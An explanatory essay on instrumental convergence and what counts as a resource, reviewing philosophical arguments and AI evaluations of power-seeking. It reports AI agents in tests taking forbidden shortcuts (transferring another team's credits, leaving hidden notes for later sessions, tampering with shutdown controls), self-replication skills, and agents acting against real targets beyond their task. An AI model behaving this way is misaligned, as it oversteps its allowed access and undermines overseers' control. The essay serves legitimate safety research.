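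Agents with different abilities may therefore want different things even if they have the same goal. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) point out that a car is much more useful for getting to work on time if you know how to drive. They also suggest that an AI system with no physical presence might want people around because it could trade with them for physical work. A system with its own robots would have less reason to want people around.

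### What an agent wants

Some goals are easy to satisfy. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, uses the example of wanting to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now. Someone with a dollar is as likely to succeed as someone with a million. Other goals, such as belonging to the middle class, rule out great wealth.

A goal can also be demanding but local. If someone only wants the books on one shelf to stay in exactly their present order, being able to do more in the rest of the world is of little use to them. It may still help a little, because they could pay for a lock or a guard, as Bostrom argued about agents that care only about one small region. But the benefit soon becomes tiny, while the effort of getting more does not.

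An agent will try to get something that widens its options only if its goals give it a use for the extra options and the benefit exceeds what it gives up to get them. To predict what real agents will do, we also need some reason to think that they have such goals. Critics of instrumental convergence disagree about which of these requirements isn't met.

### Three notions of power

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "power". Levinstein and Rushing separate three meanings:

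- Resource control power is the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control things that matter to humanity, including what other people do.
- Goal robust power is being in a good position to achieve one particular goal even if circumstances change.
- Goal agnostic power is being likely to achieve one's goal, as judged by an observer who doesn't know what the goal is.

They illustrate robustness with two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, the traveller with the money can still catch the flight. The money is a resource for the trip even if the bus runs on time and the traveller never spends it.

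The same thing can be a resource in one of these senses but not in another. The table applies the three notions to some of their examples, taking a mathematician who wants to prove important theorems as the agent with a particular goal:

| Thing | Gives control over what people need | Helps the mathematician's plans | Useful for many goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, more than money |
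| Ten million dollars | To some extent | Yes, if it takes little time to get | Yes |
| Being President of the United States | Yes | No, it would take up too much time | Only for some |
| One of Jupiter's moons | No | No | Only for a few |

The mathematician would cross the street for ten million dollars, but might not spend years earning it. Most people would take the money too, but many would avoid becoming president even if it were easy.

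Levinstein and Rushing think that agents with distant goals will usually seek goal robust power, but they question whether this will lead such agents to seize things that people need. Suppose an AI system wants to calculate the digits of π. The obvious plan is to turn as much matter as possible into computers, but a system worried about rivals or disasters might find it safer to spread hardy microorganisms that do the calculation. It might also rather have a healthy economy that keeps making better chips than own today's chip factories. They therefore recommend agnosticism, and put the chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at about 25 per cent.

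Their examples also suggest a reply. Taking control might well be the most robust plan for a system that needed large amounts of a material that people also need, or that saw people as a threat to its survival. Levinstein and Rushing accept this. The disagreement is then about how often the most robust plan requires scarce things that others also need, which a general argument about goals can't settle.

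Wentworth's definition comes closest to goal-agnostic power, since it is based on what an agent could do, not what it wants. But it doesn't depend on what an observer believes about the agent's goals. To predict behaviour from it, we have to add an assumption about those goals, and the weakest is that we know nothing about them.

### What an observer can predict about a random agent

Tarsney works out how much follows from that assumption. In his model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. At each position t in the tree, the agent can still choose from a set of lotteries, written L(t). This set represents the agent's long-term options, and a larger set means more power.

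He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, with every utility between 0 and 1. The distribution has to meet three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of different outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, so the observer doesn't favour any outcome in advance.
- The distribution doesn't rule out any range of utility functions.
- The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

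Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or evenly spread. A "random agent" is one that has such a utility function, maximizes expected utility, and picks at random between equally good choices.

Suppose now that we rank positions by power. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney then considers four ways in which position A could be more powerful than position B:

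| Relation | Meaning | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

Extra fuel is a case of inclusion. A robot at the depot with one unit of fuel can stay there or go to the bridge, and a second unit lets it reach the mine as well. If each of the three places is equally likely to be its favourite, the robot needs the second unit one time in three. In the other cases, it is indifferent and takes the fuel half the time. Overall, it takes the second unit two times out of three.

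Interiority is more demanding. Suppose a traveller can set out for any of three towns, but has a 10 per cent chance of ending up in each of the other two by mistake. A better map would reduce each chance to 5 per cent. Every traveller who cares where they end up would want the map, whichever town they prefer. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may work in roughly this way, but admits that saying they help with every goal takes quite a bit of idealization.

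With interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes will accept some risk to reach the more powerful position, and how much risk depends on its goals. To get the map, a traveller who values only one of the three towns would accept up to about an 11 per cent chance of being sent straight to a town they dislike. A traveller who is equally happy in two of the towns would accept only about 5 per cent.

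Relabelling makes it possible to compare positions that lead to entirely different places, but the predictions are weaker. Suppose an agent can either take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3, or go on to a choice between two other lotteries. One of these gives outcome 1 a chance of 1/3 and outcome 2 a chance of 1/2, and the other gives outcome 1 a chance of 1/6 and outcome 2 a chance of 2/3. The path with the choice is more powerful by permuted inclusion. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the single lottery, and every agent that prefers outcome 2 takes the other path. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make an agent any more likely to take the path with the choice, because it benefits only agents that would have taken that path anyway.

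Even permuted interiority doesn't guarantee what an agent will do. Suppose one road leads to a choice between two towns, and another leads to one of two other towns, decided by a coin toss. If the towns' utilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, about 71 per cent of agents take the road with the choice. The rest take the coin toss because the average utility of its two towns is higher than the utility of the better town on the first road.

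### Agents that are easy or hard to please

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no relation can rank every pair in every case if it is weakly convergent and its strict part is strictly convergent.

His proof compares two kinds of power. With four possible towns, an agent in one position can rule out any one town, and then has an equal chance of ending up in each of the other three. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one town to 1/2, while the others have a chance of 1/6 each. The value of each position depends on how many towns would satisfy the agent:

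| Towns that satisfy the agent | Chance of a satisfying town if it can rule one out | Chance if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four | 100% | 83% |
| Only one | 33% | 50% |

An easy-to-please agent wants to be able to avoid the worst outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants to be able to bring about the best. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which kind it is. Treating every town alike doesn't settle this, since neither description favours a particular town. Ranking the two positions by POWER requires assuming a distribution of goals.

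The definition by long-term options implies that both positions give an agent some control, but it isn't enough to predict which one agents will compete for. We would also need to know something about how their goals came about.

Tarsney thinks the convergence claim is still useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, or something close to it. Absolute power means being able to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could serve any goal better. Almost any agent would find it tempting, unless its prospects were already very good or the downsides of seeking power were very large. But he thinks we may learn little from the claim if no agent in a complex world can hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking more power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

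He also points out that power, as he defines it, doesn't have to be scarce. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested. Each then has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. They would start to compete only if they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring to one another.

### Options that come with risks

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) also studies agents with randomly selected desires but draws a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. According to Thorstad's summary, these agents are also biased towards preserving their options. But Tarsney reports that Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

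In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow explained that an agent is more likely to take an action that leads to more choices later, because that action is part of more possible plans. But such an action may also be less predictable, which makes the agent less likely to take it. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case he was discussing.

A simple example shows that extra options can outweigh the risk of not reaching them, or fail to. An agent can go to a farm, go to a harbour or take an unmarked road. The utility of each place where it could end up is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Suppose the road is equally likely to lead to a dead end or to a crossroads, where the agent can choose between two towns. The agent then takes the road 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with one-third if it chose among the three at random. Now suppose the road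 leads to the crossroads or to one of three dead ends, each with a probability of one in four. The agent takes it only 31 per cent of the time, because the choice between the towns no longer makes up for the risk of ending up at a dead end.

Gallow objects to the step from "this would help with many goals" to "an agent with unknown goals will probably choose it". A defender can reply that instrumental convergence is mainly about getting into a better position to act later, so a model should compare first moves in a longer plan. Tarsney does this, and he shows that in cases of inclusion, where one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. But getting resources in real life usually means taking risks or giving something up, and then inclusion doesn't hold.

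Gallow has a good answer to critics who think his way of assigning probabilities to desires is unrealistic. He asks which distribution they would use instead. They need to reply because the choice of distribution can determine what most agents do, as Tarsney's comparison of easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents shows.

### Having resources and pursuing them

Bostrom argues that getting resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin asks what "promote" means. The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves open what that likelihood should be compared with.

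One suggestion is to compare the action with doing nothing, but this fails when doing nothing is what promotes the goal. Suppose someone has applied for a job and will get it as long as they do nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes their goal, although it can't give them a better chance than doing nothing. Sharadin finds similar problems with other baselines and concludes that anyone who understands promotion in terms of probability should make it contrastive, so that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a stated alternative action.

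Bostrom's claim is true in one sense, because getting an extreme amount of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. But that is worrying only if those are the agent's only two options. Sharadin compares this to a man named Brett, who is more likely to get whatever he wants by eating people than by eating poison. This gives his neighbours reason to fear him only if he has nothing else to eat.

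Sharadin rejects the more worrying claim that getting an extreme amount of resources rather than a moderate amount promotes almost any goal. He argues that a moderate amount is just as good for many goals, such as buying gum. He also considers a theory on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal describes. On this theory, counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach, but having more money doesn't by itself.

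Some goals have no natural limit, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible. For such goals, an extreme amount of resources would be more useful than a moderate amount. But Sharadin distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. Pursuing an extreme amount is harder than pursuing a moderate amount, and may fail in more damaging ways. For example, someone might happily accept millions of dollars but still have good reason not to spend their life pursuing them.

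This is a strong objection to inferring from a thing's usefulness that an agent will try to get it. The definition by long-term options compares an agent with a resource to the same agent without it, and ignores what the agent would have to do or give up to get it. Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps recounting its paperclips suggests a reply, since even that modest goal gives the agent some reason to want more resources. But that reason may not be enough to justify the effort, and Sharadin thinks such reasons would usually be extremely weak.

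However, agents with modest goals can still compete, as when two people each want one stick of gum and the shop has only one left. The argument from promotion suggests that an agent is less likely to try to take everything, but it doesn't show that agents with modest goals will leave one another alone.

### From a useful thing to a dangerous aim

Bostrom claims that resources help with many goals and infers that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad points out that the argument for danger also needs the claim that agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He objects to the step from each claim to the next. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

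Thorstad argues that theorems about power-seeking don't close these gaps, partly because many of them prove something else. Turner and colleagues' theorem, for example, is about keeping options open rather than gathering resources. He notes that it is even compatible with an agent that seeks power, in their sense, by shutting itself down, if it values shutdown most. He also finds it odd to model an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand reasons not to.

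Another objection is that a result about most reward functions doesn't show what a particular agent is likely to do, because an agent acts on the goals it has. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values a decent person gives these four options would favour one of the last three, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to do any of them. To apply the theorem to AI systems, we would need to assume that their designers could easily have given them one of the rearranged goals.

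His Dreamland example is a problem for any measure that counts options. Suppose that instead of a single shutdown state, an agent can enter Dreamland, a huge network of states that it can never leave. It can move between any two states in Dreamland, but in each it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of all the patterns available outside, so the theorem implies that agents will tend to go in. If so, building a Dreamland would be an easy way to make agents harmless. One could object that agents would see that all these states are much the same, but this assumes something about what agents value, so counting options would no longer be enough to show that agents avoid shutdown.

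Wentworth's definition requires the same choice. We could treat all of Dreamland as one outcome, so that entering it leaves the agent with a single option. This seems right, but only because we think hardly any sensible goal would distinguish one sheep from another. So although the definition doesn't mention goals, we have to judge what agents might care about in order to apply it.

The best reply to Thorstad is that random goals represent an observer's uncertainty, not the way designers work. Tarsney explains that the argument for danger also depends on the claim that designers can't easily be confident, before releasing an agent, that they have given it the right goals. He doesn't defend that claim, but points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be enough to worry about. In a later paper, Thorstad suggests that such arguments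 will require more substantive assumptions, including technical ones about how a system is built.

Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that agents will pursue resources regardless of the consequences, but these reasons don't affect the weaker prediction that agents will compete for resources within limits they both accept. For example, two people who would never rob a bank may still bid against each other for a house.

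### Needs that don't come from goals

We could try to avoid assumptions about goals by starting with what a thing needs to keep existing. Anything that lasts by repairing itself has to take in energy or materials, get rid of waste and preserve some record of how to make the repairs. This is true of bacteria and robots alike, whether or not they want to survive.

This approach identifies some resources without mentioning goals, but it predicts less. It shows that a self-repairing thing depends on a supply, not that it will plan ahead, gather more than it needs or stop others from getting any. To predict that bacteria in a dish will compete for sugar, we also need to know that they multiply and that the sugar is limited. The approach also leaves out things that are useful but not necessary, such as money that a chess robot could spend on tutors.

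### How narrow can the class of goals be?

Most of these objections are compatible with defining resources relative to a particular class of goals. We could call something a resource for a class if having more of it widens an agent's options in a way that helps with many goals in the class. We would still have to decide which class to use.

The definition predicts nothing if the class of goals is too wide, for example if it includes every way of ranking whole histories. Limiting the class to goals about final outcomes allows some predictions, but the definition still can't rank every pair of positions, as the example of the four towns shows.

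With a suitable class, we can make definite predictions. Suppose a road has 99 stops beyond the depot, each one unit of fuel from the last. Two robots start at the depot, and each robot's favourite place is equally likely to be any of the 100, independently of the other's. The table shows how likely they are to have a use for different amounts of fuel:

| Fuel on offer | Chance that one robot has a use for it | Chance that both do |
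|---|---|---|
| 99 units, when both tanks are empty | 99% | 98% |
| 50 units, when each robot already has 49 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 unit, when each robot already has 98 | 1% | 0.01% |

An observer who knows nothing else about the robots can be almost sure that both want some fuel when they have none, but has no reason to expect a struggle over the last unit. "Robots seek fuel" is therefore a good prediction when they have little fuel but a poor one when they have plenty. Even when both robots want fuel, they will compete only if there isn't enough for both and the fuel is worth the effort.

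Narrowing the class improves the prediction. If we learn that both robots are mining robots and that the mine is at the last stop, we can be sure that both have a use for the final unit. Likewise, neither has a use for more than ten units if we learn that both deliver only to the first ten stops. But we can no longer conclude anything about robots in general from what we learn about mining robots.

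At the extreme, the class contains only one agent's goal, and a resource is whatever helps that agent, given what it wants and can do. This definition may help the agent plan, but we can't use it to predict what anyone else will want. As Levinstein and Rushing note, a doctorate in finance helps someone who wants to make money, but not someone who wants a part in a Hollywood film.

We can still use a narrow class of agents to predict competition if we can tell that two agents belong to it without first finding out whether they want the thing they might compete for. For example, we can predict that two farmers in a dry valley will both want water, because we can see that they grow crops. But if we define the class only as agents who want water, we have to find out whether each farmer wants it before we can predict anything.

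## What do tests of AI systems count as a resource?

Researchers have begun to test whether real AI systems acquire resources. They mostly test systems based on language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some tests measure what a system can acquire when told to, and others measure what it acquires unasked, which is the behavior the convergence claim is about. The tests also differ in what they count as a resource.

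### What systems can acquire when told to

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Here, a resource is something a copy would need to run.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. The strongest systems did best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to install a copy on the compute and keep their access to it. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified, so success doesn't guarantee that a system could do the same in the real world.

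These figures measure ability. A system that buys compute because it was instructed to is not evidence for instrumental convergence. AISI reports no evidence that any of the models it covers, which were released up to October 2025, tried to copy itself spontaneously.

### Tests that score what a system writes

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 study by Yufei He and colleagues, tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories: avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-replication, avoiding monitoring, deception and "strategic alignment". Resource acquisition is not one of the categories, although hacking and self-replication may involve it.

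*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) reused the scenarios with several versions of the model Qwen3. Another model judged each response and counted it as convergence if the response proposed or endorsed a strategy such as avoiding shutdown. Hoscilowicz added one of two short instructions to every scenario. The first told Qwen3 to put finishing its objective first and to keep control of the resources it needed, and the second told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. For one version, the convergence rate was 81.69 per cent with the first instruction and 2.82 per cent with the second.

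The gap of almost 79 percentage points shows that the model's answers depend heavily on its instructions, but not what the model would do without either instruction. A response can also count as convergence even if the model acquires nothing, because endorsing a strategy is enough.

*Cortex* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a judge model scores answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they express a desire for power, including resources. The score depends on what an agent says, so an agent that quietly moves funds could get the lowest score while one that only talks about wanting money gets the highest.

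### What systems acquire unasked

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), an earlier attempt to score power, uses 134 text-based adventure games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its measure of an agent's power as the sum of the agent's physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. On ten of the games, an agent trained only to earn points had a power score of about 164, compared with 100 for an agent choosing actions at random. Nobody had told it to seek power, but the games' writers may have awarded points for the same actions that bring power.

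Two benchmarks from 2026 give systems ordinary office work instead. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) puts a language model in charge of an isolated test computer for ten maintenance tasks in a row. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks", and compares what the system does with the minimum each task requires. Resource acquisition includes hoarding, exploring the network and collecting unnecessary data. One example is taking computing time from other programs.

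The researchers tested seven models on 2,800 tasks in total. A judge model flagged 51 cases of power-seeking of any kind, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. Resource acquisition averaged only 0.87 per cent before the human review. To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the researchers told one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to seek more privileges and a wider role. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and the model's average score for resource acquisition was 7.4 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent in the ordinary runs.

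Measuring only the excess makes sense for detecting danger, but it leaves out part of what the convergence claim predicts. If a robot needs ten units of fuel for a job and takes exactly ten, its excess is zero, even though it took the fuel for the reason Omohundro gave, which is that fuel helps with the job.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, count particular actions rather than an excess. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbid. In two tasks, the shortcut gets the agent more of something, either credits from another team's budget or a place in the queue for computing time through a higher-priority account. In a third, the agent leaves hidden notes for its own future sessions, and in a fourth it moves tokens into a restricted reserve so that an audit passes. The other three shortcuts interfere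 with maintenance or shutdown controls.

The researchers ran ten models three times on eight versions of every task, and found shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Each version of the tasks had 210 runs, so we can compare how often a change in the situation led to a shortcut:

| Change | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
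|---|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | 4 | 37 |
| Permit the shortcut | 4 | 17 |
| Make the rules vague | 4 | 14 |
| Make success critical | 4 | 4 |
| Keep the shortcut permitted but make it useless | 17 | 1 |

The last row is the best evidence that usefulness matters. Agents had permission to take the shortcut in both versions, but they almost stopped taking it when it no longer helped with the task, as we would expect if they acquire things as a means to an end.

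However, it doesn't show that the models want resources in general. In one run, the official procedure left a team 500 credits short, and GLM-5.1 transferred exactly 500 from another team. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. An agent with a general interest in credits would have had some reason to take more than 500. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish convergence across different final goals.

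Systems have also gone beyond their tasks on the open internet. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real targets outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes sustained action against real people "beyond the remit of their task". But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). The ten runs therefore show that systems can go beyond their instructions, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

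### Would these things still matter later?

By Wentworth's definition, something that a system acquires is a resource only if it widens the system's long-term options. The things that these tests count differ a great deal in this respect:

| Item | Does it still widen the system's options a year later? |
|---|---|
| An hour of rented compute | Only if the system used the hour to make or earn something that lasts |
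| Money | Yes, if the system still controls it and can spend it |
| A verified account with a cloud provider | Yes, if the account stays open and the system can pay |
| A password | Only until someone changes it or closes the account |
| A saved note | Only if the system can read it and couldn't easily find out the same thing again |

An hour of compute can't be saved for later, so its long-term value to a system depends on what the system does with it. A system that uses the hour for a calculation and discards the answer is no better off the next day, while one that earns 20 credits in that hour may still have them a year later. If a system can always buy another hour for 2 credits, already having one is worth at most 2 credits to it.

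A password is more like a position than a stock, because it lets the system reach whatever the account contains and a second copy gives no further access. A password can also outlast the agent that obtained it. In AISI's July test, one agent left behind account credentials that agents in later runs found and used. The credentials widened the later agents' options, but the first agent's run was over, so it had no options left. The first agent could still benefit in the sense that the later agents were working on the same challenge.

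A note's value depends on how much work it would take to replace. A note of a file's location saves ten minutes if the system could find the file again in that time, while a note of something no one can ever observe again could not be replaced if it were lost.

The AI systems tested in RepliBench were best at obtaining compute and money, but a system that soon loses access to a rented machine has gained very little in the long run. The skill closest to Wentworth's definition of a resource is keeping access, which was one of the systems' weakest.

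The definition also creates a problem for tests in a sandbox. A run of *SysAdmin* has ten tasks of at most 25 turns each, so it lasts at most 250 turns. If the experimenters then delete the sandbox, nothing the system collected can help it afterwards. A system that expected this would have no long-term reason to collect anything. A low rate of acquisition could therefore mean that the system isn't inclined to gather resources, or that it correctly saw no later use for them. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear, and suggest tests that last for days or weeks.

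### What a test of long-term options would vary

The closest existing measure is in Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They adapt empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens later, to agents that read and write text. They choose a future state at random instead of using a fixed horizon, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ that the state is k steps away. The average delay is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 steps for γ = 0.9 and 99 steps for γ = 0.99.

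In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with boxes. Its empowerment was lowest when fixed boxes shut it in, higher when there was an open route, and highest when it could push the boxes aside. Estimates of empowerment based on the agent's text closely followed direct calculations, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

Song and colleagues use this measure to assess an agent's general ability, not to identify resources. It is based on the actions the agent tends to take, whereas the original empowerment measure uses the best possible choice of actions. A robot that always stays at the depot would score zero, even if a full tank gave it many options. To test whether something is a resource, we would also have to compare the agent's options with and without it.

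A test of the convergence claim would need to vary the agent's goal while keeping the available items the same. In *Instrumental Choices*, each task has its own goal and its own shortcut, so we can't tell whether agents with different goals would take the same thing. Experimenters could instead give one system twenty different tasks in the same workspace, including some for which extra compute is useless, and leave extra compute available without mentioning it. If the system took the compute in most of the tasks, this would be evidence of convergence, though imperfect, because a task assigned to a language model isn't necessarily its final goal. Harris and Suo avoided this problem in their grid experiments on POWER by calculating the best policy for each goal directly.

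The test would also need to vary the task's time horizon. Suppose the system can take either five hours of compute that expire tonight or one hour a day for a month. The five hours are better for a job due in the morning, while the daily hour is better for a month-long project. A system that takes the five hours in both cases is responding to the amount of compute on offer now, not to its long-term options.

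Finally, the experimenters would need to vary how much is lost when the system moves or converts what it acquires. Suppose it can have 100 hours of compute at site A or 90 at site B, and some tasks have to run at A and others at B. If moving the allowance between sites uses up 5 hours, the 100 hours at A are better for every task, because they become 95 at B. If moving uses up 20, they become only 80, so the 90 hours at B are better for tasks that run there. Systems with different goals should therefore all choose A when the loss is small, but make different choices when it is large. If they always chose the larger allowance, or always chose the site where their task runs, they wouldn't be taking the loss into account.

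Testing three goals, three horizons and three conversion costs would require 27 combinations. Shortcuts are rare, with only four in 210 runs of the standard version of *Instrumental Choices*, so each combination would need many runs. Using 210 for each would require 5,670. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost about $300, so at the same price the larger test would cost about $1,000. But their runs were limited to 30 minutes, and runs lasting weeks would cost far more.

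Experimenters could reduce this cost by saving the sandbox at the end of a short run and moving its clock forward by a month, so that rentals expire and passwords change. They could then give the system a task they hadn't disclosed during the run, once with the things it had acquired and once without them. Repeating this with many tasks would show which of those things still widened its options.
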